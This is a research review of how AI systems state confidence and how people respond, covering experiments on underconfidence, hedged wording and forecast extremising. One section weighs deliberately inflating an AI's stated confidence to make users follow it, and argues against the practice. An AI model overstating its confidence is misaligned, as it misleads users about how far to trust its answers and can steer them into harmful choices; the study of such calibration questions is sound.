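Suppose a user in the underconfident group starts with b = 0.57 and w = 0.6, close to the average. The AI states 50%, which has log-odds of zero, so she estimates a 64% chance that it is right. It is right, and at the group's average learning rate, b rises to about 0.75. The next time the AI states 50%, she will estimate 68%. If she had instead seen a wrong answer at a stated 10%, the main effect would have been to raise w to about 0.95, and she would have learned to treat low confidence from this AI as a real warning.

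By the last trial, the group's average b had reached 2.5 and its average w was between 2.7 and 2.9. At those values, a person reads a stated 50% as about 92% and a stated 10% as about 3%. In effect, people had learned to correct the AI's stated confidence.

In the underconfident group, b moved more than three times as fast after the AI's right answers as after its wrong ones, because an AI that keeps being right while stating 50% confidence is the clearest evidence of underconfidence. Fewer than 15% of people in this group failed to learn, compared with 44% in a fourth group, where the AI was less likely to be right when it stated higher confidence.

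This is good evidence that people can correct for steady underconfidence. It doesn't show that they would do so in ordinary use, because the experiment made learning unusually easy in two ways.

First, the AI's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far more clearly than any real AI's does. In the distributions Li and Steyvers published, an answer stated at 50% in the underconfident group was right more than 99% of the time, one stated at 10% was wrong more than 99% of the time, and only answers at 20% or 30% left much doubt. Someone who knew the best rule would have judged correctly on 97% of trials whether the AI was right. These distributions give an AUROC of more than 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for the language models' verbal confidence in the first section. With signals as weak as those models give, people would need far more than 50 trials to learn how to read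 the AI, and would gain less from it.

The other problem is that users often don't find out whether the AI was right. In the model, a user who never finds out has no error to learn from, so b and w don't change. Underconfidence makes this problem worse. The woman with the tax return, for example, will probably never learn that the AI was right. Someone who follows overconfident advice is more likely to discover the mistake, because they have acted on it. If so, users will tend to correct for overconfidence sooner than for underconfidence. This is a guess based on the learning rule, and no experiment here tests it.

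Temporary underconfidence may hurt users even when feedback is immediate. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look them up. A control group saw 60 answers with reasonable confidence and earned 5.2 cents per question over the last 45. A second group saw the same kind of answers, except that five near the start were right but had a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. This group earned 4.2 cents per question over the last 45, although the AI's confidence had returned to normal by then. When the five answers were confident errors instead, earnings fell to 4.0 cents.

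So five underconfident answers reduced what people gained from the next 45 by almost a fifth, a loss we would miss if we looked only at those five. This effect on later answers also helps explain why the result differs from that of Li and Steyvers, whose AI was underconfident in the same way throughout. People can learn to adjust for consistent underconfidence, but a few stray underconfident answers mainly make them less certain how to interpret the rest.

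### The case for overstating confidence

If people give AI advice too little weight, a developer might help them by making the AI sound surer than it should. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) pursued this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, the study mentioned in the first section in which people decided better with an overconfident AI. They first studied how people respond to advice, collecting nearly 8,000 responses from 246 people on four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions: dating a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing someone's income level from census data.

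People marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. They left it unchanged about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore built a two-stage model. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the mark, and another predicts how far. Both use the person's first answer, the AI's advice, and personal details such as age and education.

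They then searched for the stated confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. The AI's recommended answer always stayed the same, and its confidence changed according to a formula:

stated log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The log-odds are those of the recommended answer, so they are never negative, and β sets a floor on stated confidence. With β = 1, the AI's stated confidence is never below 73%, even when it is close to guessing. The search selected a large β, and Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people have little use for advice below a certain level of confidence.

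The formula also worked on real people. Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 Americans for each task and showed half of them the inflated confidence, which improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same formula in Britain, where it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant.

Inflating the AI's confidence did help, but the details suggest that it worked mainly by getting people to follow a very good adviser more often, rather than because people need overconfident advice. The AI was right about 90% of the paintings, while people working alone were right about 64%. Anyone who just copied the AI would have beaten nearly everyone who thought about its advice. In a follow-up with paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed some people the same high confidence on every answer,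 so they couldn't use it to tell which answers were better. On a measure that adjusts for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant confidence, 28.5 with the inflated confidence and 19.0 with the original.

Participants may also have had a poor idea of how accurate the AI was. In the first round, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that it was about 80% accurate. If later participants read the same figure, it was too low for paintings and cities, the two tasks where inflating the AI's confidence helped most. The researchers checked the calibration of the advice only across all four tasks combined, so it may also have been underconfident on those two. Part of the apparent benefit of overstatement could then come from correcting an understatement, and an accurate figure for each task might have had the same effect.

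Earlier research on human advisers helps explain why inflated confidence persuades people. We tend to treat a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one, a habit psychologists call the "confidence heuristic". Fregosi and colleagues cite several studies of it and note that it is strongest when people have no direct information about accuracy. Participants in the 2022 experiments lacked that information on each question, because nobody told them whether the AI had been right. Confidence counts for less once people can check a speaker's accuracy. Tenney and colleagues concluded in 2007 that calibration matters more than confidence for a witness's credibility. People may also forgive an underconfident speaker more readily than an overconfident one, which would fit the slightly smaller drop in earnings that Dhuliawala and colleagues found after underconfident answers.

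### Should an AI overstate its confidence?

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that altering their AI's stated confidence could mislead people, and they describe the method as "not currently suitable for practical use". The idea still deserves serious consideration, because an accurate confidence number that users misread may leave them worse off than an altered one.

Adjusting stated confidence to offset how people interpret it is easier to defend for words than for numbers. If everyone hears "94%" as 80%, a defender can argue that an AI that is 80% sure is honest when it says 94%, because listeners end up with an accurate belief about its confidence. That argument is reasonable for words, which have no fixed probability. But a percentage has a public meaning, and some people will use it for other purposes, such as deciding whether to pay for a second opinion. The practice would also break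 the rule in Anthropic's constitution against conveying more confidence than Claude has. Li and colleagues warn that a company that adjusts confidence to influence users could steer them into choices that harm them. An insurer, for example, could use the same method to sell policies.

The supposed translation also stops working once users get to know the AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback and assumed that they would respond the same way throughout. In Li and Steyvers's overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 within 50 trials, so people had learned to discount the AI's stated confidence. As users do this, a developer who inflates confidence will gain less and less from it, and could respond only by inflating it more.

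Changing the stated confidence may lose some information. If α is 1 and β is 2, an answer that deserves 55% confidence is stated at 90%, and one that deserves 90% is stated at 98.5%. A careful user with an exact record could still tell them apart, but most people would treat both as "very sure".

Inflating stated confidence also turns ordinary mistakes into confident ones, and users react badly to those. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors that people saw early in the betting game. People who saw none later earned 5.3 cents per question, those who saw five earned 4.0, and those who saw nine earned 2.9.

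Even if nobody learned anything, users differ in how they read confidence, so a correction that helps one can hurt another. Suppose an AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and two people each start with the opposite answer, based on independent evidence. Ann is 70% sure of her answer and habitually halves the log-odds of anything an AI tells her. Beth is 85% sure of hers and takes the AI literally.

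- If the AI states 80%, Ann hears 67% and keeps her answer. She should have switched, and she lowers her chance of being right by 26 points. Beth keeps hers too, and she is right to do so.
- If the AI states 94%, Ann hears 80% and switches, as she should. Beth now switches as well, and lowers her chance of being right by 17 points.

Overstating the AI's confidence helps Ann but hurts Beth. Whether it helps on average depends on how many people resemble each of them, and an AI can't tell which one a new user resembles. Vodrahalli and colleagues work through cases where the best adjustment for a particular person is to *under*state the AI's confidence.

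A single adjustment is even harder to justify when one mistake is worse than the other. The 2022 formula treats both as equally bad, but the homeowner with the damp stain should call a plumber even at a 20% risk of a leak. If she were a sceptic like Ann, she would hear an honest 20% as 33% and still call. Overstating confidence in "no leak" to offset her scepticism could do harm because, as the previous section showed, overstated confidence can stop her from calling. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that a developer could choose a different formula where one mistake is very harmful. The developer would need to know how bad each mistake would be for each user, as well as the user's habits.

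In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) propose a more honest way to adapt confidence to users, which is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence. They try to explain why calibrated confidence sometimes serves people badly. Calibration is an average. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, but on 90% of those where the user feels unsure and only 50% of those where she feels sure. The stated confidence is too low when she feels unsure and too high when she feels sure. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that confidence can be perfectly calibrated overall and still leave a sensible user unable to find the best policy, if she always trusts the AI more when its confidence is higher. With separate calibration, a stated 70% means 70% whether or not the user feels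 sure.

In practice, the improvement has so far been small. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. By choosing which cards to show, they controlled how well people's confidence fitted with that of a perfectly calibrated AI. Among people whose first guess was poor, those in the good-fit groups made the best final guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the bad-fit group. But recalibrating the AI for the bad-fit group led people to make the best guess only about 2 points more often.

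The method may have another advantage if people use the same AI for a long time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy can be learned more efficiently when the two kinds of confidence are perfectly aligned. Overstating the AI's confidence works best on people who learn nothing about the AI, so it lacks this advantage.

On this evidence, overstating an AI's confidence makes sense only when the AI is much better than its users, all of them discount its advice, they never find out how accurate it was, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A developer who knew all that could instead tell users how much better the AI is.

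### Why the results differ

In all four main experiments, people followed the AI less when it stated less confidence, and this led them to reject right answers.

They seem to clash over whether overconfidence hurts. It cost people 39% of their gain with Li and colleagues' photographs, but improved decisions for Vodrahalli and colleagues, one of whose tasks was also to recognise American cities. Most of the difference probably comes from how good the AI was compared with its users. The table shows what to expect per 100 questions if the AI's mistakes and the person's are unrelated:

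| Task | Person alone | AI | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City photographs (Li and colleagues) | 65% | 70% | 24 | 20 |
| Sarcasm (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 73% | 78% | 21 | 16 |
| Income (same) | 70% | 78% | 23 | 15 |
| City photographs (same) | 71% | 87.5% | 26 | 9 |
| Paintings (same) | 64% | 90% | 33 | 6 |

When people follow the AI more often on the paintings, they gain about five right answers for each one they lose, so almost anything that makes them follow it will help, including a false claim about its confidence. With Li and colleagues' photographs, the gains and losses are nearly equal, so people need to know when to follow the AI, and inflated confidence makes that harder. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw the same pattern across their tasks, with larger gains where the AI was more accurate.

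The same figures suggest that underconfidence does the most harm when an AI is far more accurate than its users. If it leads them to reject advice at random, the smaller the gap in accuracy, the smaller the loss. If so, a given amount of underconfidence will do more harm as AI systems improve, unless their users improve as well.

The results also seem to conflict on whether people can correct for underconfidence. Li and colleagues' participants couldn't after a warning and 10 practice photographs, while Li and Steyvers's participants could after 50 trials. But the first group had one extra right answer to learn from and opinions of their own to defend, and the second had near-perfect signals and no other information. Real users are probably somewhere in between. They may use an AI for years, but they see few clear outcomes, and they ask about many subjects on which its confidence may be wrong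 in different ways.

We don't know how far these numbers apply outside the experiments. Participants played for small sums or received a flat fee, and the results had no effect on their lives outside the study. Li and colleagues expect people to be more conservative when a decision could do serious harm. That might lead people to reject even more underconfident advice, or to follow it if it warns of danger. Of the four ways underconfidence can hurt users, the experiments measured only rejected answers, not needless checks, unnecessary precautions or answers the AI withheld. They also treated every mistake as equally bad.

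The form of the advice also matters. In these experiments, people saw an answer with only a number or a short label showing confidence, so they had little else to judge it by. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help in a more natural setting, where the AI also explained its answers. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Chatbots also usually give reasons, and they usually express doubt in words rather than numbers.

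## Experiments and counts on hedged wording

Readers interpret the same hedge differently, whereas a percentage has one literal meaning. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) presented people with hedged answers in seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Some readers' ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap. The real disagreement may be a little wider, because the researchers excluded six of their 70 readers for interpreting strong phrases as weak or weak ones as strong.

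Japanese readers took the strongest phrases to express less confidence than readers of the other six languages did, so an AI whose wording is about right in English could easily seem underconfident in Japanese.

Readers can also respond to mild doubt almost as if no answer had been given. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on trivia answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". The rate fell to 4% for "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", the same as for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", even though someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say that they are not 100% sure.

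A model can also use the same hedge at many levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a claim by repeating the question and counting how many of the new answers were consistent with the claim. They then averaged this figure for each hedge, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. Someone who had learned the average confidence behind each of GPT-5's hedges on one set would misjudge its confidence by 11 points on average for new questions from that set, and by 26 points for questions from another. People in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to correct an AI's percentages, but hedges would be harder to correct for people who asked about several subjects.

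Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. For most models, the phrases' ranking stayed fairly consistent from one set of questions to the next, but partly because it included answers with no hedge. Without those answers, the rank correlation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39 (1 means the same order every time). So a user can learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

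The best models can choose a suitable phrase if they have the probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models predictions from a simulated forecasting system and had them pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked phrases whose usual expert meaning was within 8 points of the true probability on average, while most of the others missed by 24 to 41 points.

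It is harder for a model to report how likely its own answer is to be right. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 small and medium-sized models on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the models computed internally for each option were better calibrated than the confidence they stated in words or numbers. Their stated confidence was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, even falling below 25% on four-option questions, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

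### "I'm not sure, but…"

An early experiment found that hedges can help even when they carry no information. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For some participants, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

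| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal one had smaller effects that were not significant.

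The averages in the table imply that the first-person hedges cut agreement with wrong answers from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed above 90%. This estimate is rough, but it fits an exploratory analysis in which Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers.

People probably managed this because they could check the answers. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. They were about as accurate on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, so the hedges seem to have made them warier of everything the AI told them.

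This doesn't show that random hedging is a good policy. The AI was right only about half the time, so people had little to lose by doubting it, and those with no AI did about as well as those who saw the hedges. Half of the extra searches would have been to check answers that were already right. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which would be a loss if the AI were usually right.

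### Hedges placed with and without the answer key

If randomly placed hedges can help, we might expect hedges to help much more when they appear on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to recreate a pattern of four pieces. Only the person could see the pattern, and only the AI could see the 24 pieces available. The person might ask for "the pink spiral piece", and the AI would place a piece and report back. If two pieces fitted the description, the AI could place the wrong one without the person noticing. Referential uncertainty is doubt about which object a description refers to.

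The researchers recruited 210 people in the UK, who read the recorded exchanges up to one of the AI's messages. They then chose whether to carry on, undo the placement, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had placed the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- **Generic:** the AI's original message.
- **Described:** the original message and a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.
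- **Hedged:** the description, with a hedge on about half of the wrong placements. The researchers used the answer key to place these hedges, so none appeared on a right placement.
- **Self-hedged:** the description, with the same hedge wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high.
- **Visible board:** the original message and a view of the AI's board.

For the self-hedged version, the researchers separately asked the AI how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the person meant. They added a hedge if the AI's probabilities were more spread out than an even split among about four pieces.

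| Version | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The description alone significantly reduced acceptance of wrong placements, by 21 points, and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. If an AI can tell users exactly what it did, they may be able to find any mistake themselves.

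Using the answer key to decide where to hedge helped further. Acceptance of incorrect placements that carried a hedge fell significantly, from 59% in the described group to 34%. Acceptance of correct placements fell from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant difference.

The AI's own uncertainty was a much poorer guide. It led to hedges on 42 placements, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of those 29 fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the 13 that were right fell from 87% to 49%. The first drop was not significant, and the researchers didn't test the second separately. Across all right placements, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was not significant either (p = 0.09). People accepted right placements more often than wrong ones by 37 points when the hedges followed the answer key but by only 10 points when they followed the AI's uncertainty, a significant difference.

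Did the self-placed hedges prevent more errors than they cost in rejected right placements? Suppose one person judges all 42 flagged placements. Using the measured drops before rounding, we get:

- Wrong placements no longer accepted: 29 × 0.158 = 4.6
- Right placements no longer accepted: 13 × 0.37 = 4.8

So the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The result looks worse if we include placements without a hedge. In 100 placements, 64 of them wrong, the overall acceptance rates imply that self-placed hedges prevented 4.4 errors but lost 6.7 right placements. Hedges placed with the answer key prevented 13.2 errors and lost 1.8 right placements. Most of the differences between the self-hedged and described groups could be chance, so we can't say that self-placed hedges did harm, but we see no sign that they helped.

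The precision of 69% was only slightly better than random hedges would have achieved, since the AI was wrong on 64% of placements. Poelitz and colleagues found one reason for this when they added look-alike pieces to the board. The models they tested made many more mistakes, but their uncertainty barely rose. They tended to switch from the right piece to a single look-alike, with almost as much confidence as they had placed in the right one.

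### How precise hedges must be

We can work out in general when hedges do more good than harm. Let q be their precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Let w be how much a hedge reduces acceptance of a wrong answer, and r how much it reduces acceptance of a right one. Finally, let C_w be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and C_r the cost of rejecting a right one. The average hedge then saves q × w × C_w and costs (1 − q) × r × C_r. It helps if

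q > (r × C_r) / (w × C_w + r × C_r)

If people react equally to hedges on right and wrong answers, w and r cancel, leaving C_r / (C_w + C_r). This is again the action threshold from decision theory, applied to the probability that the answer is wrong. If C_w and C_r are equal, more than half of the hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to help on net.

In the puzzle study, w was 0.158 and r was 0.37, so with equal costs the break-even precision was about 70%. The self-placed hedges, at 69%, almost exactly reached it. This table shows how the figure changes with the costs:

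| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one | Break-even if people react equally | Break-even with the puzzle study's reactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times | 10% | 21% |
| 3 times | 25% | 44% |
| Equal | 50% | 70% |
| One third | 75% | 88% |
| One ninth | 90% | 95% |

The break-even depends only on the ratio of r to w. If everyone reacted half as much to every hedge, the required precision would stay the same, but hedging would do half as much good or harm.

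Hedges will often reduce acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, because people accept more right answers in the first place. Suppose a hedge halves acceptance. In the puzzle study, it would have cut acceptance of the flagged right placements from 87% to 43.5%, and of the flagged wrong ones from 57% to 28.5%. If rejecting a right placement is as bad as accepting a wrong one, about 60% of the flagged placements would have to be wrong for the hedge to break even. So the better users already are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the larger the share of hedged answers that must be wrong for hedging to help.

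Checking had the opposite effect in the medical experiment. The hedges led people to drop wrong answers but hardly any right ones, so r was close to zero and even imprecise hedges could raise accuracy. The puzzle participants had no board to look at and could not settle the matter with an internet search, so they could only guess which hedges to believe. This suggests that a hedge is much safer when the user can check the answer quickly and reliably, although C_r should then include the time spent checking.

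The two possible mistakes in the puzzle study may not have been equally bad either. People who saw self-placed hedges were no more likely to undo a placement than the described group. They mainly gave more specific instructions (18.5% of turns, against 10.8%). Repeating an instruction for a correctly placed piece wastes a little time, while accepting a wrong piece can spoil the puzzle. If the second mistake is three times as bad, the break-even is 44% and the AI's hedges were easily precise enough. But nothing happened after participants made their choice, so we don't know how bad either mistake would have been in a real game.

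### How models hedge unprompted

Chatbots usually hedge without being asked for their confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a preregistered study, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question came in a complete version and one with a key detail missing. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters classed the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive, and counted plain statements as qualified.

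The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Hedging was therefore a sign of error, but only a weak one, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

The AUROC was so low mainly because the models rarely hedged. The two hedging rates imply that in about two thirds of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, neither answer would be hedged. When exactly one was hedged, it would be the wrong one 72% of the time.

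In factual answers, then, unhedged errors are a more common problem than unnecessary hedging. The models were wrong on about 44% of the questions they answered. Out of 100 answers, about 33 would be wrong and unhedged, while only six would be right but hedged. Even those six don't show underconfidence, because hedged answers as a group were right 36% of the time.

Missing information made little difference to how often the models hedged their wrong answers. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, but the difference was not significant.

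The exact rates may not apply to other models or settings. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and some weak hedges counted as qualified. They also tested no proprietary models, but the general pattern appears in those too. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) looked for hedges in 5,460 free-text answers about MRI scanners from GPT-5.4, two Claude models and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was right 37% of the time and the others about 60%. For every model, hedging predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

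Models also rarely express doubt about instructions. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle conversations with newer models and found that GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 6% of instructions and GPT-5 on 17%. Fewer than 1% of the replies contained a general hedge. GPT-5 asked for clarification roughly twice as often on turns where the AI in the recording then placed the wrong piece, so its questions were at least partly directed at the instructions that needed them.

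As models become more accurate, needless hedging could become the larger problem. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers to hedge, so a smaller share of its hedges can fall on wrong answers even if it gets better at recognising its errors. The researchers found this pattern in the puzzle replays when they calculated what would happen if each model hedged the more uncertain half of its placements. GPT-5.5's uncertainty predicted its errors better than GPT-4.1's did, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.55. But only 45% of GPT-5.5's hedges would have been on wrong placements, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1, because GPT-5.5 got 33% of its placements wrong and GPT-4.1 got 47% wrong.

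The effect is much larger for a model that is nearly always right. Suppose a model is wrong on only 10% of factual questions but hedges at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, which were a quarter of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Four out of five of its hedges would then be on right answers. If users reacted equally to all hedges, the hedges would help only if accepting a wrong answer were more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. If users reacted as participants in the puzzle study did, it would have to be more than nine times as bad. For half of its hedges to be on wrong answers, the model would have to hedge fewer than 3% of its right answers while still hedging a quarter of its wrong ones.

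## Forecasting records and the correction of cautious probabilities

Underconfidence is easier to measure in forecasts of public events than in everyday advice, where nobody knows exactly what probability "I think" stands for and many questions never get a definite answer. A forecaster gives a number and the event either happens or doesn't, so after a few hundred questions we can see whether the numbers were too cautious. We can also apply a formula that corrects the old forecasts for caution and measure how much more accurate they would have been.

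Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The rain forecaster in the first section, who gave 40% or 60% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, would score 0.20 on average. Correcting the probabilities would lower this to 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. In general, misstating a probability in either direction adds the square of the error to the expected score. The remaining 0.16 comes from uncertainty in the weather, so correcting the probabilities cannot remove it.

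### Why forecasts end up too close to 50%

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and most of their calibration error was underconfidence. They seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't avoiding commitment altogether, but they were more underconfident about hard questions and about forecasts that mattered more for policy. One plausible reason is that analysts get more blame for a confident mistake than for being too cautious about a correct forecast.

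Averaging can also produce cautious forecasts, even if none of the forecasters is cautious. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explained why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

Averaged forecasts tend to be too cautious partly because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right probability for an event is 90%, and three forecasters with random errors give it 55%, 90% and 98.5%. The low forecast is 35 points too low, but no forecast can be more than 10 points too high, so the average falls to about 81% while the median stays at 90%.

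Their other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose a bill is as likely to pass as not, and three analysts each learn something different that raises the chance to 70%. Each is right to say 70% given what they know, so the mean and the median are both 70%. But if the three pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew all of them would add up the log-odds, as the woman with the tax return did, and arrive at 93%. If all three analysts had read the same report, 70% would be correct, so the right adjustment depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

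Forecasters' scores fit this account. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared ways of combining human forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Among members of the public, the median forecast scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, the two scores were much closer, at 0.111 and 0.112. We would expect this if superforecasters make smaller random errors. Their median was still too cautious, and scored best after Alur and colleagues multiplied its log-odds by 1.72. Missing information could explain that, and so could individual caution like that of the intelligence analysts.

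### How extremising works

Extremising moves probabilities away from 50% by a formula. When there are several forecasts of the same event, a common version is:

log-odds of combined forecast = d × average log-odds of the individual forecasts

When d = 1, this is an ordinary average of log-odds. If three equally informed forecasters share no evidence, d should be 3, because multiplying the average by three gives the sum of their log-odds.

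Machine-learning researchers know almost the same formula as Platt scaling, which corrects a single probability p:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds of p + b

To see the connection, call G the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities that the event will happen, and H the geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the average log-odds is the logarithm of G / H. Multiplying it by d raises the odds to the power d, and the combined probability is

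G^d / (G^d + H^d)

If b is zero, Platt scaling turns p into p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), which is the extremising formula for a single forecaster. Alur and colleagues conclude that extremising is Platt scaling applied to the geometric mean.

Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 85%, and d is √3, or about 1.73. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.73, which average 1.07, or 74%. Multiplying the average by d gives 1.85, or 86%. Using the geometric means of the probabilities (G = 0.714) and of their complements (H = 0.245) gives the same answer. Multiplying each forecast's log-odds by d separately turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

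### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues used this correction in a system they built at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, the system ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times, and each run did its own news searches. A supervising model then looked up facts the runs disagreed on, and a final step multiplied the log-odds of the result by √3.

They added that last step because they found that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". In one example, o3 had to say whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It began at 62%, listed some risks and settled on 60%. In another, it had to say whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 estimated a 0.13% chance that someone would break it in any given week, which implies about 99.4% for the month.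 It lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. (The Olympics took place that month, so a little extra doubt was reasonable.)

The hedging in these examples is real but very mild. If 62% and 98% were the right forecasts, lowering them added 0.0004 and 0.0001 to the expected Brier scores. Alur and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that gives 60% to an event that deserves 85%, which would add 0.0625.

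They suspect that the hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. They did not test this, and ratings might easily have the opposite effect, since people in the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues rated advice as more useful when the AI was more confident. Asking the models to hedge less made little difference.

The formula worked better. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a plain average of the ten runs scored 0.1140, and the corrected forecasts scored 0.1076. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so the supervising model may account for some of the improvement. In a separate comparison, the supervised forecasts scored 0.1125, so the formula would account for about three quarters of the improvement.

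Alur and colleagues took the factor of √3 from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasters to avoid fitting it to the benchmark. The best factor for their system was 2.27. In the log-odds model used earlier, this corresponds to an AI with a = 0.44, slightly more underconfident than the one that advised the homeowner about her damp stain. Forecasts between 60% and 80%, and between 20% and 40%, improved the most. The correction hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and forecasts near 0% or 100% have little room to improve.

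Some of the caution may come from averaging, because the ten runs searched separately and so had partly different evidence, like the three analysts with the bill. If so, the average would have needed extremising even if every run had been calibrated. Someone who asks a chatbot about the future usually gets one run, and a correction that suits an average of ten may be too strong for a single run.

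### When the correction makes forecasts worse

Extremising moves every forecast further in the direction it already leans, so it makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. If an event gets a forecast of 40% and then happens, the Brier score is 0.36. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns the 40% into 33% and raises the score to 0.447. If the event doesn't happen, the score improves from 0.16 to 0.11. The harm when the forecast leans the wrong way is therefore larger than the benefit when it leans the right way, and the correction pays off only if the forecasts are right often enough:

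| Original forecast | After multiplying log-odds by √3 | Correction helps if such events happen more often than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

A calibrated forecaster falls short of the last column in every row, so extremising will always make their forecasts worse.

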